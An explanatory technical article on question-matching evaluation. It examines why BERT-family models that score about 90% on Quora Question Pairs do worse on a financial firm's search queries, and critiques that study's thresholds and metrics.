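# Why pretrained language models that top public benchmarks can fail on specialised data: the case of question matching

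## What do scores on public question-matching benchmarks measure?

Question matching is the task of deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. Question-and-answer sites need it to keep one page per question, and companies with prepared answers need it to match a customer's question, however it is worded, to the right answer. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, gives a typical pair in "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a longer sentence that begins "If I had to choose between learning Java and Python", which are worded differently but can share one answer.

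Since 2018, the usual tool for question matching has been the pretrained language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of general text and then adapted to a particular task. Three such models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, match the official labels on about 90% of the pairs in Quora Question Pairs (QQP), the best-known public benchmark. Teams in finance, medicine and technical support have reported much lower scores on their own users' questions.

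### Pretraining and fine-tuning

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model processes about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. The training software picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) and usually blanks them out. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the model better at predicting the original tokens from the text on both sides. The model also learns to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. Neither task needs human labels, so the training text can run to billions of words.

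The second stage, fine-tuning, continues training from those parameters on labelled examples of one task. Devlin and colleagues add a small output layer and adjust the whole network in three passes over the data, which takes at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors. The resulting model is specialised for that task. BERT fine-tuned on QQP, for example, has been trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled Quora pairs, none of which were used to train BERT as downloaded.

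RoBERTa and XLNet change the first stage. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's design but trained it for longer on ten times as much text (160 gigabytes against 16), dropped the exercise with two passages, and blanked out different words each time a sentence reappeared. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) replaced the blanks with predicting the words of a passage one after another in a randomly drawn order. It can therefore use "New" when it predicts "York", whereas BERT, with both words hidden, predicts each separately.

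### How a model decides on a pair

*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reprints a pair of questions from QQP, "What are the best resources for learning Ukrainian?" and the same question with "Turkish" in place of "Ukrainian". The pair's official label is "not duplicate".

A cross-encoder takes in both questions at once. The software joins them into a single sequence, with a special marker in front and a separator between them, and in every layer of the network each token can draw on every other token, including those in the other question. "Ukrainian" and "Turkish" therefore meet inside the model. At the end, the vector C (a list of numbers) that stands at the opening marker passes through the output layer W, and a function called softmax turns the result into two probabilities that add up to 1:

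p = softmax(C Wᵀ)

The model labels a pair "duplicate" if the probability of that label exceeds one half. Some cross-encoders instead produce a single score between 0 and 1. The one in *Semantic Matching from Different Perspectives* (2022) counts a pair as similar if the score is 0.5 or higher.

With sentence embeddings, the model processes each question alone and produces one vector for each, u and v. The comparison comes afterwards, through the cosine of the angle between them:

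cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The Ukrainian and Turkish questions share every word but one, so their vectors probably lie close together. If their cosine is 0.86, the system merges the two questions at a threshold of 0.80 but keeps them separate at 0.90. The model does not supply a threshold, so somebody has to choose one, preferably using labelled pairs, and the best value for one collection of questions may not suit another.

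Embeddings are attractive because they are fast. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, calculated that finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences with a cross-encoder requires almost 50 million comparisons, which take about 65 hours on one graphics processor. Their embedding model runs once per sentence, which takes about five seconds in total, and computing the cosine similarities takes another hundredth of a second.

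The faster embedding model can do worse than the cross-encoder on unfamiliar topics. Reimers and Gurevych also tested both designs on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, and measured how well the models' ranking of pairs agreed with the human ranking (100 is perfect agreement). With all three topics in the training data, the cross-encoder reached 74.8 and the embedding model 74.1. When they trained on two topics and tested on the third, the scores fell to 57.2 and 50.7. They suggest that a cross-encoder can still compare the two texts word by word, while an embedding model has to map each text to a suitable position even when its topic was not in the training data. The test covered only three topics and used arguments rather than questions, but the cross-encoder also lost more than 17 points.

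### Quora Question Pairs and GLUE

Quora released its dataset to encourage work on duplicate detection. The release reflects its product principle that each distinct question should have a single page, according to the announcement copied in Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release*. The dataset contains 404,290 pairs built from 537,361 different questions (Chopra, Agrawal and Ghosh, 2021, *Applying Transfer Learning for Improving Domain-Specific Search Experience*). Of these pairs, 149,263, or 37%, are labelled "duplicate". Quora did not draw the other 63% at random, which affects what a model can learn from them.

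Quora cautioned that the labels are imperfect, and the 25 randomly chosen pairs that Nangia and Bowman print support this. A question about preparing for a job interview is labelled a duplicate of one about preparing for "my first job interview", and "How do you know if you're in love?" is labelled a duplicate of a version that adds "or just attracted to someone". Yet a question about European countries with mostly free university education for Indians is not labelled a duplicate of one about countries with free education for Indian students. Each label is defensible on its own, but it is hard to state a rule that would produce all of them.

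QQP became a standard test through GLUE, a set of nine English language tasks with a public leaderboard. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled the tasks from existing datasets. About 364,000 of the public pairs are for training, and the remaining 40,000 or so form a development set for checking progress. The leaderboard scores competitors' predictions on a further 391,000 pairs, whose labels Quora shared privately with the organisers. Wang and colleagues note that this hidden set "has a different label distribution than the training set", but give no figure.

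### Accuracy, precision, recall and two kinds of F1

The missing figure matters because GLUE reports both accuracy and F1 for QQP, and the share of duplicates affects them very differently. The table shows a hypothetical classifier on 1,000 pairs, first with QQP's public share of duplicates and then with a lower one. In both cases, it catches about 86.5% of duplicates and wrongly flags about 11% of the other pairs.

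| | 370 duplicates in 1,000 | 180 duplicates in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates caught (true positives) | 320 | 156 |
| Duplicates missed (false negatives) | 50 | 24 |
| Other pairs wrongly flagged (false positives) | 70 | 91 |
| Other pairs correctly left alone (true negatives) | 560 | 729 |
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 88.5% |
| Precision | 82.1% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 86.5% | 86.7% |
| Positive-class F1 | 84.2 | 73.1 |
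| Macro F1 | 87.3 | 82.9 |

Accuracy is the share of all pairs that the classifier gets right. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that really are duplicates (320 of 390 in the first column), and recall is the share of duplicates that it flags (320 of 370). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN stand for true positives, false positives and false negatives. This is positive-class F1, since the 560 true negatives play no part in it. Macro F1 repeats the calculation with "not duplicate" as the class of interest, which gives 90.3 in the first column, and averages the two results.

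When duplicates become rarer, positive-class F1 drops by eleven points, while accuracy barely changes. The classifier is no worse at recognising either kind of pair, but there are more non-duplicates for it to flag by mistake.

Chopra and colleagues describe GLUE's F1 as an unweighted macro average, but this appears to be an error. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, distributes GLUE scoring code that calls a standard F1 function with its default setting, which is positive-class F1. The published scores also suggest that GLUE uses this version. One of Wang and colleagues' early models has 83.4% accuracy and an F1 of 76.6 on the development set, but when 37% of pairs are duplicates, a classifier with that accuracy must have a macro F1 of at least about 79.7.

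### What the leaderboard scores show

Chopra and colleagues took the scores of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet from the GLUE leaderboard on 28 September 2020. The other rows below come from Nangia and Bowman, who had people do the task and fine-tuned BERT on small samples of the training data. All scores are for the hidden test set, though the human score is based on 500 pairs drawn from it.

| | Labelled QQP pairs used for training | Accuracy | F1 |
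|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, majority of five | 20 each | 80.4% | 59.5 |
| BERT | 500 | 75.4% | 51.2 |
| BERT | 1,000 | 77.8% | 55.8 |
| BERT | 5,000 | 82.2% | 61.0 |
| BERT | about 364,000 | 89.3% | 72.1 |
| RoBERTa | about 364,000 | 90.2% | 74.3 |
| XLNet | about 364,000 | 90.4% | 74.7 |

An accuracy of 90% sounds close to perfect and an F1 of 72 to 75 does not, yet both describe the same predictions. The two numbers together also reveal roughly how many duplicates the hidden set contains. Let e be the share of pairs a model gets wrong and t the share that are correctly flagged duplicates. Then F1 = 2t / (2t + e), and so

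t = F1 · e / (2(1 − F1))

BERT's error rate of 10.7% and F1 of 0.721 imply that the duplicates it correctly identified make up about 13.8% of the test set. The duplicates it missed can add at most 10.7%, its total error rate, so the total share of duplicates is between 13.8% and 24.5%. The other two models' scores narrow this range to between about 14% and 24%, compared with 37% in the public data.

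A program that always answers "not duplicate" would therefore score somewhere between 76% and 86% on GLUE's hidden set, compared with 63% on the public data. A score of 90% is much less impressive against that baseline, and BERT with 500 training pairs may do no better than the constant answer.

The lower share of duplicates also helps to explain a drop of almost 19 points in F1 between two sets of Quora questions, which has nothing to do with specialised domains. Wang and colleagues tested an older type of model, a recurrent network with pretrained word vectors called ELMo. It scored 88.0% accuracy and 84.3 F1 on the development set, almost exactly as in the first column of the table of counts. On the hidden set it scored 85.7% and 65.6. Reducing the share of duplicates to 18%, as in that table's second column, would lower F1 to about 73 without changing accuracy. F1 fell further than that,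 so the hidden pairs probably differ in some other way as well.

Less than three F1 points separate the first of the three models from the last, partly because the RoBERTa and XLNet entries are ensembles while the BERT entry is a single model. An ensemble combines the predictions of several fine-tuned models (five to seven for RoBERTa). Yang and colleagues compare single models on the development set, where BERT has 91.3% accuracy, RoBERTa 92.2% and XLNet 92.3%. When they trained XLNet on the same text as BERT, it beat the best of three BERT variants by 0.4 points.

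All three models comfortably beat the human baseline, which looks odd for a task about the meaning of everyday questions. Nangia and Bowman gave crowd workers short instructions and 20 practice examples, then took the majority vote of five workers on each pair. They report that it was hard to write concise instructions that matched Quora's labels, because they had no access to the dataset's guidelines and could not infer simple ones from the data. The workers therefore had to guess at Quora's labelling convention, which BERT could learn from 364,000 examples. BERT trained on 5,000 examples scores about the same as the workers, whose accuracy was measured on 500 pairs and so has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way.

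Nangia and Bowman then looked only at pairs on which all five workers agreed. Human accuracy rose to 89.4% and BERT's to 92.5%, so the gap shrank from about nine points to three. Much of BERT's advantage thus comes from pairs on which people disagree, where knowing how Quora's labellers tended to decide helps more than understanding the questions. BERT's skill is still real, since it also does well on the clear cases. But its leaderboard score combines the ability to recognise a paraphrase with the ability to predict Quora's labels, and only the first has an obvious reason to carry over to a bank or a hospital.

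### From GLUE to MTEB

GLUE soon stopped being useful, and its organisers followed it with the harder *SuperGLUE* (2019), which has no question-matching task. The tracking site CodeSOTA treats both leaderboards as effectively retired since late 2022. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes many benchmarks of this type as saturated, meaning that top scores leave little room for improvement, and argues that their human baselines are also unreliable.

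Someone choosing a model for question matching today is more likely to consult the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, or MTEB. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing MTEB v2* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues launched it in 2022 to test embedding models on a broad range of tasks, including classification, clustering, reranking and retrieval (finding the documents that answer a query). *MMTEB* (2025) extended it to many more languages and introduced a new English task list, MTEB(eng, v2). The similarly named MTEB v2, released in October 2025, is a new version of the software with better support for cross-encoders. MTEB's page now lists specialised tasks such as legal, code and healthcare retrieval, and more than 1,000 languages.

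The current English leaderboard covers 41 tasks, according to Future AGI, a software vendor. Judging pairs of texts is one category among several, so a model can have a high average because it does well on other kinds of task. Rankings also change quickly. NVIDIA's NV-Embed-v2 led the original English leaderboard in August 2024 and is 24th on the new one. Larger models do not always rank higher. The best-performing public model in *MMTEB* had 560 million parameters, which is small by recent standards.

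### Three things called "off-the-shelf"

A model is off-the-shelf in a domain if nobody has trained it on that domain's data. The term covers three different products, and the 90% score is for only one of them.

Pretrained BERT cannot classify two questions as duplicates until it is fine-tuned, because it lacks the output layer that gives the answer. People sometimes work around this by averaging the model's output vectors for each question and comparing the averages by cosine similarity. Devlin and colleagues warn that the vector at the opening marker is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. Reimers and Gurevych tested both kinds of embedding on seven sentence-similarity tests. The opening-marker vector reached an average rank correlation of 29.2 with human judgements, and the averaged BERT vectors reached 54.8. Averaged vectors from GloVe, an older technique that gives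 each word one fixed vector, reached 61.3. BERT reached 74.9 after they fine-tuned it to produce embeddings, using about a million sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other. These tests used general language, so raw BERT embeddings may score poorly on financial queries for reasons unrelated to finance.

Leaderboard figures are for models fine-tuned on a public dataset such as QQP. Such a model has a working output layer and a cut-off of one half, and in QQP's case both reflect Quora's labels and the share of duplicates in its public data. Applying the model unchanged to another organisation's questions is the most direct test of whether benchmark skill transfers.

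General embedding models, such as those MTEB ranks, have had further training to place similar texts close together, so they avoid the weakness of raw BERT. They still lack a similarity threshold for deciding whether two questions match. The rank correlations above do not show whether a good threshold exists, since they depend only on the order of the similarity scores. Accuracy and F1 do depend on the threshold, so a study that reports either for such a model is also testing the choice of threshold. A study that compares the low score of raw BERT embeddings on its own data with BERT's 89.3% on GLUE is comparing two different models, because the GLUE score comes from a BERT model fine-tuned on the task.

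## What did the study of a financial firm's search queries show?

Fidelity Investments, an American financial services company, wanted its website to answer customers' searches directly by matching each query to a question with a prepared answer. Chopra and colleagues at the company built a system for this and compared it with XLNet, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Models that score about 90% on QQP reached only 71% to 75% on Fidelity's own pairs, and the researchers concluded that off-the-shelf models "fail miserably" on domain-specific data.

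The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The Quora scores and the Fidelity scores come from different models with the same names. The published figures also imply that the models labelled nearly every Fidelity pair a duplicate, which may be due more to the chosen threshold than to the financial content.

### Fidelity's data

Chopra and colleagues took their queries from searches on Fidelity's website and from customers' chats with representatives. They labelled 6,391 pairs by hand and used 5,196 for training and 1,195 for testing. In both sets, 67% of the pairs are duplicates, compared with 37% in QQP's public data.

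The queries look very different from Quora's questions. A customer who types "poa" may mean "What is power of attorney?", and "eft routing number" is short for a full question about electronic fund transfers. Some customers misspell words ("Factnol Trding" for "fractional trading"), and others type fragments such as "select sell all shares instead".

The researchers describe the pairs as randomly picked. But two queries drawn at random from a search log would almost never mean the same thing, so some earlier step must have brought likely matches together. Without knowing that step, it is hard to tell whether the non-duplicates are close in meaning or obviously unrelated.

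The study also doesn't report how often two people agreed on a label, so the highest score a model could reasonably reach is unknown and may be well below 100%. In *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation*, Theron (2023) cites a check of 200 QQP pairs in which an independent reviewer agreed with Quora's label 83.5% of the time.

Another problem favours Fidelity's own system. The 6,391 pairs contain only 6,419 different questions, so each question appears in about two pairs on average. The researchers do not mention keeping the questions apart when they split the data. Unless they did, many test questions also appeared in the training pairs, which could help only a system trained on Fidelity's data.

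### The five-score ensemble

Fidelity's system computes five similarity scores for each pair and combines them. Two come from a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older type of neural network that processes a sentence one word at a time. Two copies of the network with identical parameters each turn one question into a vector of 75 numbers, and the system compares them. The network receives each known word as a word2vec vector, a fixed list of 300 numbers learned from news articles. Chopra and colleagues first trained the network on 323,479 Quora pairs and then added their own training pairs.

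Before the network processes a query, the software rewrites variants of a product name in one form, so that "401(K)" becomes "401k", and uses a prepared list to expand abbreviations, so that "IRA" becomes "individual retirement account". The first LSTM score uses the resulting text. For the second score, the software also reduces verbs to their base form and plural nouns to the singular.

The third score compares the average word vectors of the two questions. It ignores word order, which helps with terse queries that have little grammar. The fifth score is the cosine similarity of the questions' RoBERTa sentence embeddings.

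The fourth, the "fuzzy-match score", is the researchers' own invention and deals with spelling. Word2vec has no vector for a misspelt word, so the LSTM cannot connect "factonal" with "fractional". The fuzzy-match algorithm works as follows:

1. It splits both questions into words and finds the words they share. If they share none, the score is 0.
2. It compares each remaining word of one question with the remaining words of the other by spelling. The similarity is 1 minus the normalised edit distance, which is based on the number of letters to insert, delete or replace. A value of at least 0.6 counts as a partial match.
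3. If the spelling differs too much and both words have word2vec vectors, it compares their meanings by cosine similarity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Here 0.55 is enough, so "cost" can match "fees".
4. It adds up the similarities of the partial matches and calculates

score = (shared + partial) / (shared + matched + unmatched₁ + unmatched₂)

Here "shared" is the number of identical words, "partial" is the sum of the similarities, "matched" is the number of words in the first question with a partial match, and the last two terms are the numbers of words left over in each question. For example, "cost of factonal trading" and "cost of fractional trading" share three words. Changing "factonal" to the ten-letter "fractional" takes two insertions, so the similarity is 0.8 if the distance is divided by the length of the longer word. The score is (3 + 0.8) / (3 + 1) = 0.95.

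The algorithm as published returns 0 for one of the pairs that Chopra and colleagues use to show why they needed such a score, "Fractional Trading" and "What does Factnol Trding means". The two have no correctly spelt word in common, so the algorithm stops at the first step, before comparing the misspelt words.

A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes, uses the five scores to classify the pair as duplicate or not. Fidelity put the system into production. To keep it fast, the engineers calculate the vectors for all prepared questions in advance, so only the customer's query needs processing when it arrives.

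### The reported results

The table combines the results for the four off-the-shelf models with those for two versions of Fidelity's system. The F1 columns reproduce the figures from Chopra and colleagues, who describe them all as macro F1. That description is wrong for the first three rows that have a Quora figure.

| | QQP accuracy | QQP F1 | Fidelity accuracy | Fidelity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
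| XLNet | 90.40% | 0.747 | 70.96% | 0.53 |
| BERT | 89.30% | 0.721 | 72.05% | 0.58 |
| RoBERTa | 90.20% | 0.743 | 74.56% | 0.65 |
| DistilBERT | 88.50% | not given | 72.47% | 0.61 |
| Fidelity's system, four scores | 81.17% | 0.80 | 74.81% | 0.74 |
| Fidelity's system, with RoBERTa as fifth score | 81.18% | 0.80 | 75.65% | 0.75 |

The off-the-shelf models lose 16 to 19 points of accuracy. But if the test pairs have the reported share of duplicates, a program that always answers "duplicate" would score about 67%. XLNet beats that baseline by four points and RoBERTa, at 74.56%, by less than eight. Fidelity's purpose-built system had thousands of in-house examples and a glossary of abbreviations, but it scored 75.65%, only about one point higher than RoBERTa.

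Part of the gap remains after a correction for these baselines. On Fidelity's pairs, BERT makes about 15% fewer errors than always giving the same answer would. On GLUE's hidden test set, the reduction is between a quarter and just over half, depending on the exact share of duplicates. BERT does worse on Fidelity's queries, whichever version of the model each column refers to.

### Two kinds of model under one name

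In the Quora columns, "BERT" is the cross-encoder that Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned on Quora pairs. Chopra and colleagues call the RoBERTa and XLNet entries multi-task ensembles, but Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on each task separately, and Yang and colleagues mark their Quora score as a single-task result. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, measured the DistilBERT score on the public development set, so it is not a leaderboard score.

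In the Fidelity columns, each name refers to a sentence-embedding model that had never trained on question pairs. It is the kind that Reimers and Gurevych trained on about a million sentence pairs labelled for inference, from the collections SNLI and MultiNLI. During training, the network turns the two sentences into vectors u and v, and a small classifier predicts one of three labels (implies, contradicts or neither) from the vectors and the differences between their entries:

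o = softmax(W(u, v, |u − v|))

After training, users discard the classifier and compare u and v by cosine similarity. The formula does not include the cosine, so training gives no particular meaning to a value such as 0.7. The labels also describe a different relation from "same question", because one sentence can imply another without meaning the same thing.

This substitution lowers scores even on general text. Reimers and Gurevych tested the same kinds of model on a benchmark of news, image captions and forum posts, measuring rank correlation with human ratings of similarity. Embeddings from the large version of BERT scored 79.2 when trained only on inference data and 86.1 when also trained on the benchmark's own examples. A cross-encoder with the same combined training scored 88.8, almost ten points above the embeddings trained only on inference data. Correlation and accuracy are different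 measures, so those ten points cannot simply be subtracted from Fidelity's gap.

The developers make modest claims for these embeddings. SBERT's documentation, *NLI Models*, recommends them for "coarse-grained similarity". The Hugging Face page for *nli-bert-large*, a large BERT trained in this way, now advises against using the model because it produces embeddings "of low quality".

Methods without fine-tuning also fall well short on Quora's own questions. Theron tried several embedding models on QQP and searched for good thresholds, but the best result came from GPT-4, which answered directly after seeing five labelled examples and had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.82. For a system that only answers yes or no, AUC is the average of the share of duplicates it catches and the share of other pairs it correctly rejects, so guessing gives 0.5. *TinyBERT* (2019) reports 91.1% accuracy and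 an F1 of 88.0 on QQP's development set for a small, fine-tuned relative of BERT, which works out at about 0.90 on the same measure. So some of the drop from the leaderboard to Fidelity's results would probably have appeared if the researchers had tested their embeddings on Quora's questions.

In Fidelity's table, XLNet has the highest accuracy on the Quora data and the lowest on the in-house data, but its last place may have nothing to do with financial language. Reimers and Gurevych had already found that XLNet generally produced worse sentence embeddings than BERT on ordinary text.

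### What happened at a threshold of 0.7

Chopra and colleagues counted a pair as a duplicate if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.7. They say they found this value empirically and used it for all four models. They also used 0.7 as the cut-off for their own system's output, where it gave the best precision of the values they tried.

The paper does not list how many duplicates each model caught or missed, but its published figures allow an approximate reconstruction. RoBERTa's accuracy of 74.56% means that it got 891 of the 1,195 pairs right and 304 wrong. Call the number of duplicates it caught a. It then correctly rejected 891 − a other pairs, and its macro F1 is

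½ [ 2a / (2a + 304) + 2(891 − a) / (2(891 − a) + 304) ]

The macro F1 equals the reported 0.65 when a, the number of duplicates RoBERTa identified correctly, is about 758, which leaves about 133 correct rejections. Since 67% of the pairs are duplicates, there are about 801 duplicates and 394 other pairs, so RoBERTa missed about 43 duplicates and wrongly flagged about 261 other pairs. The same calculation works for the other models. It can be checked for Fidelity's system because the paper also gives that system's precision, 0.93, which together with its accuracy implies the reported macro F1 of 0.75.

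| | Correct, of 1,195 | Labelled "duplicate" | Other pairs wrongly flagged | Duplicates missed | Positive-class F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 848 | about 95% | about 340 | about 10 | 0.82 |
| BERT | 861 | about 91% | about 310 | about 25 | 0.82 |
| DistilBERT | 866 | about 87% | about 285 | about 45 | 0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 891 | about 85% | about 260 | about 45 | 0.83 |
| Fidelity's system, five scores | 904 | about 50% | about 40 | about 250 | 0.79 |
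| Always "duplicate" | about 801 | 100% | about 394 | 0 | 0.80 |

Nearly all the off-the-shelf models' errors were pairs that they wrongly judged to be the same. They missed at most about 45 of 801 duplicates, whereas Fidelity's system missed about 250. The "poa" example suggests the opposite mistake, that unfamiliar abbreviations and clipped wording would make the models miss many duplicates.

A threshold of 0.7 was evidently low for these embeddings, since most pairs of queries about financial accounts scored above it whether or not they matched. With a higher threshold, the models would have wrongly flagged fewer pairs as duplicates and missed more real ones. The abbreviations might then have become a serious problem, but results at a single threshold cannot show whether they would have, or how well the embeddings separate matching pairs from non-matching ones at the best threshold.

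The low macro F1 scores mostly reflect this imbalance. XLNet correctly identified only about 55 of the 394 non-duplicates, so its F1 for that class is about 0.24, which lowers the average. Its F1 for duplicates is 0.82, higher than that of Fidelity's system.

### How secure is the ensemble's lead?

Fidelity's system got 904 of the 1,195 test pairs right and RoBERTa got 891, a lead of 1.1 percentage points. With that many pairs, an accuracy near 75% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the lead is well within either score's margin of error.

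Because both systems labelled the same pairs, they can be compared more directly on the pairs where they disagreed, since exactly one of them is right about each. RoBERTa labelled about 1,020 pairs "duplicate" and Fidelity's system about 595, so they must have disagreed on at least roughly 400 pairs. Fidelity's system was right on 13 more of the disputed pairs than RoBERTa was. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 39.

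The choice of the fifth score weakens the comparison further. Chopra and colleagues tried embeddings from all four models for this score and kept RoBERTa's because they did best on the test set. With the other embeddings, the system got 898 or 899 pairs right, five or six fewer than with RoBERTa's. Choosing the best option on the same data used for the final score tends to make that score slightly too high. Without any pretrained embedding, the system led RoBERTa by three pairs.

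Fidelity's system leads in macro F1 by 0.75 to 0.65, a gap much too large to dismiss as chance. But the researchers tuned their system for precision, while the models they compared it with used a threshold at which they labelled almost every pair a duplicate. On positive-class F1, RoBERTa leads by 0.83 to 0.79. Labelling every pair a duplicate also scores slightly higher than Fidelity's system on that measure.

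The system is clearly more precise than RoBERTa. When it labels a pair "duplicate", it is right 93% of the time, compared with about 74% for RoBERTa at a threshold of 0.7. A financial company may reasonably prefer leaving some searches without a direct answer to giving wrong answers about retirement accounts. RoBERTa might also reach 93% precision at a higher threshold, but the study does not report how many duplicates it would then catch.

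The test also differs from the system's job in production, where the software compares a query with all the prepared questions and returns the one with the highest score. The software succeeds if the right question scores highest, regardless of the threshold. RoBERTa's embeddings could rank the right question first for most queries and still do badly at the test's threshold of 0.7.

### Correcting the Quora F1 scores

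Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that their system is 7 to 9 points less accurate than the leading models on QQP, but they consider it better on F1. They compare its macro F1 of 0.80 with leaderboard scores of 0.721 to 0.747 and report an advantage of at least 0.079, although the smallest advantage in their figures is 0.053, over XLNet. The larger problem is that the leaderboard scores are positive-class F1, which is usually lower than macro F1 when duplicates are rare.

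The leaderboard's accuracy and F1 are enough to work out a macro F1 for BERT. This calculation is a reconstruction and does not appear in the paper. As shown earlier, the two figures imply that correctly flagged duplicates make up about 13.8% of the hidden test set. The correctly rejected pairs make up the rest of the accuracy, 0.893 − 0.138 = 0.755, and the error rate is 0.107. The F1 for non-duplicates is therefore

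2 × 0.755 / (2 × 0.755 + 0.107) ≈ 0.934

and the macro F1 is the average of 0.721 and 0.934, or about 0.83. The result does not depend on how the errors divide between missed duplicates and wrongly flagged pairs. The same steps give about 0.84 for both RoBERTa and XLNet.

Fidelity's system is thus three to four points behind on macro F1, whereas the paper reports it as five to eight points ahead. Even this comparison understates the gap, because the researchers tested their system on 80,872 pairs chosen at random from Quora's public data, while the leaderboard uses the hidden test set, which has a lower share of duplicates. *TinyBERT*'s development-set scores are a closer match, because they also come from public data. They imply a macro F1 of about 0.90 and an accuracy of 91.1%, each about ten points higher than Fidelity's system achieved.

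The same mix-up makes BERT's drop look smaller than it was. Read as macro F1, the published figures show BERT falling 14 points, from 0.72 on Quora to 0.58 on Fidelity's pairs. The corrected drop is 25 points, from 0.83 to 0.58. On positive-class F1, however, BERT appears to improve from 0.72 to about 0.82, because duplicates are much more common in Fidelity's data. Since the direction of the change depends on which F1 is used, neither version is a good measure of how hard financial language is.

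### The missing experiments

The study gives good evidence for the narrow claim that embeddings trained on sentence-inference data, with a cosine threshold of 0.7, are poor at deciding whether two Fidelity queries match. This was a reason to reconsider using such a model unchanged. It also shows that a company with about 5,000 labelled pairs of its own can build a matcher precise enough to put into service.

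The study does not show that financial language caused the low scores, because the Quora and Fidelity results also differ in training data, model design, decision method, share of duplicates and who labelled the pairs. Running the same embeddings on QQP at a threshold of 0.7 would have shown how much of the drop was unrelated to Fidelity's data. Applying a cross-encoder fine-tuned on Quora to Fidelity's pairs would have tested whether benchmark skill transfers. Fine-tuning BERT on the 5,196 in-house pairs would have shown how much domain-specific labels add. *Semantic similarity estimation for domain specific data using BERT and other techniques* (2025) reports an experiment of this last kind on another set of Fidelity questions.

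The researchers blame short, misspelt and ungrammatical queries, but they based this explanation on the pairs that a different model, their LSTM, got wrong. The LSTM cannot represent a word that is missing from its vocabulary. RoBERTa can encode any text, including "Factnol", because it builds words out of smaller units, as Liu and colleagues explain. It may still misunderstand the word, but Chopra and colleagues did not publish a breakdown of RoBERTa's errors that would show whether it does.

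## How large is the gap when like is compared with like?

The size of the gap depends on the specialised data. Older sentence encoders separate matching from non-matching pairs 5 to 11 points less well on Fidelity's questions than on Quora's. BERT fine-tuned on definitions from computer science is 17 points less accurate than BERT fine-tuned on QQP, but QQP also supplies far more training pairs. A recent embedding model does at least as well on medical questions written by doctors as on Quora's questions.

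### Harder data and unsuitable training

A low score on specialised data can have two causes, which people often confuse. The pairs may be hard to judge even for a model trained on pairs of the same kind, or the model may have trained on different data that prepared it badly. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) uses three scores to distinguish these causes.

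Suppose a model trained on Quora's pairs scores 90 on Quora and 75 on a bank's questions. Calderon and colleagues call this 15-point loss the source drop. Now suppose the same model scores 80 when it trains on the bank's own pairs. Training on Quora instead of the bank's data then cost 5 points, which they call the target drop. The other 10 points remain even with the right training data, so they reflect harder pairs:

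source drop = target drop + difference in difficulty

90 − 75 = (80 − 75) + (90 − 80)

If a model trained on the bank's pairs scored only 70, the model trained on Quora would be the better of the two. Its 15-point source drop would then not be evidence that the wrong training data had hurt it.

Calderon and colleagues measured these drops for 21 models on seven language tasks, with more than 14,000 combinations. For fine-tuned models, the difference in difficulty accounted for 27% to 96% of the variation in the source drop, depending on the task. Some of that link is arithmetic, because both quantities are calculated from the score on the original domain. None of the tasks was question matching, and the closest was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, RoBERTa averaged 89.3 when the training and test texts came from the same genre and 87.8 when they did not. On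 identifying opinions about particular product features, it lost 24 points.

When a model is trained on a domain's own data, its score also depends on how much of that data it gets. Calderon and colleagues therefore gave every domain within a task the same number of training examples. Comparisons with QQP rarely match training sizes in this way, because few organisations have close to its 364,000 labelled pairs.

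### Off-the-shelf encoders on Fidelity's questions

R. Prashanth, who also worked at Fidelity, wrote *Semantic similarity estimation for domain specific data using BERT and other techniques* for a 2019 conference and posted it online in 2025. Prashanth ran the same encoders on both Quora's and Fidelity's questions, one of the experiments missing from Chopra and colleagues' study.

Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) has two versions, a transformer like BERT and a faster network that starts by averaging word vectors. Facebook's InferSent is an LSTM trained on sentence-inference data. Prashanth used all three without further training. For comparison, he added a string-matching program that does not model meaning. It reduces words to their base forms, sorts them alphabetically and divides twice the number of matching characters by the total number of characters in the two questions.

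The Fidelity set contains 3,757 pairs, of which 45% are duplicates. Prashanth chose the thresholds by maximising the sum of the share of duplicates caught and the share of non-duplicates correctly rejected, whereas Chopra and colleagues applied a fixed cut-off of 0.7 to the encoders.

The table also gives the AUC, which for similarity scores is the probability that a randomly chosen duplicate scores higher than a randomly chosen non-duplicate. It does not depend on the threshold or the share of duplicates.

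| | QQP accuracy | Fidelity accuracy | QQP AUC | Fidelity AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not duplicate" | 63.1% | 54.7% | 50 | 50 |
| String matching | 64.5% | 67.6% | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| InferSent | 67.9% | 65.5% | 75.9 | 70.8 |
| USE, averaging version | 70.9% | 63.4% | 79.9 | 68.5 |
| USE, transformer version | 73.9% | 67.7% | 82.7 | 72.9 |
| BERT fine-tuned on Fidelity's pairs | not tested | 80.3% | not tested | 88.4 |

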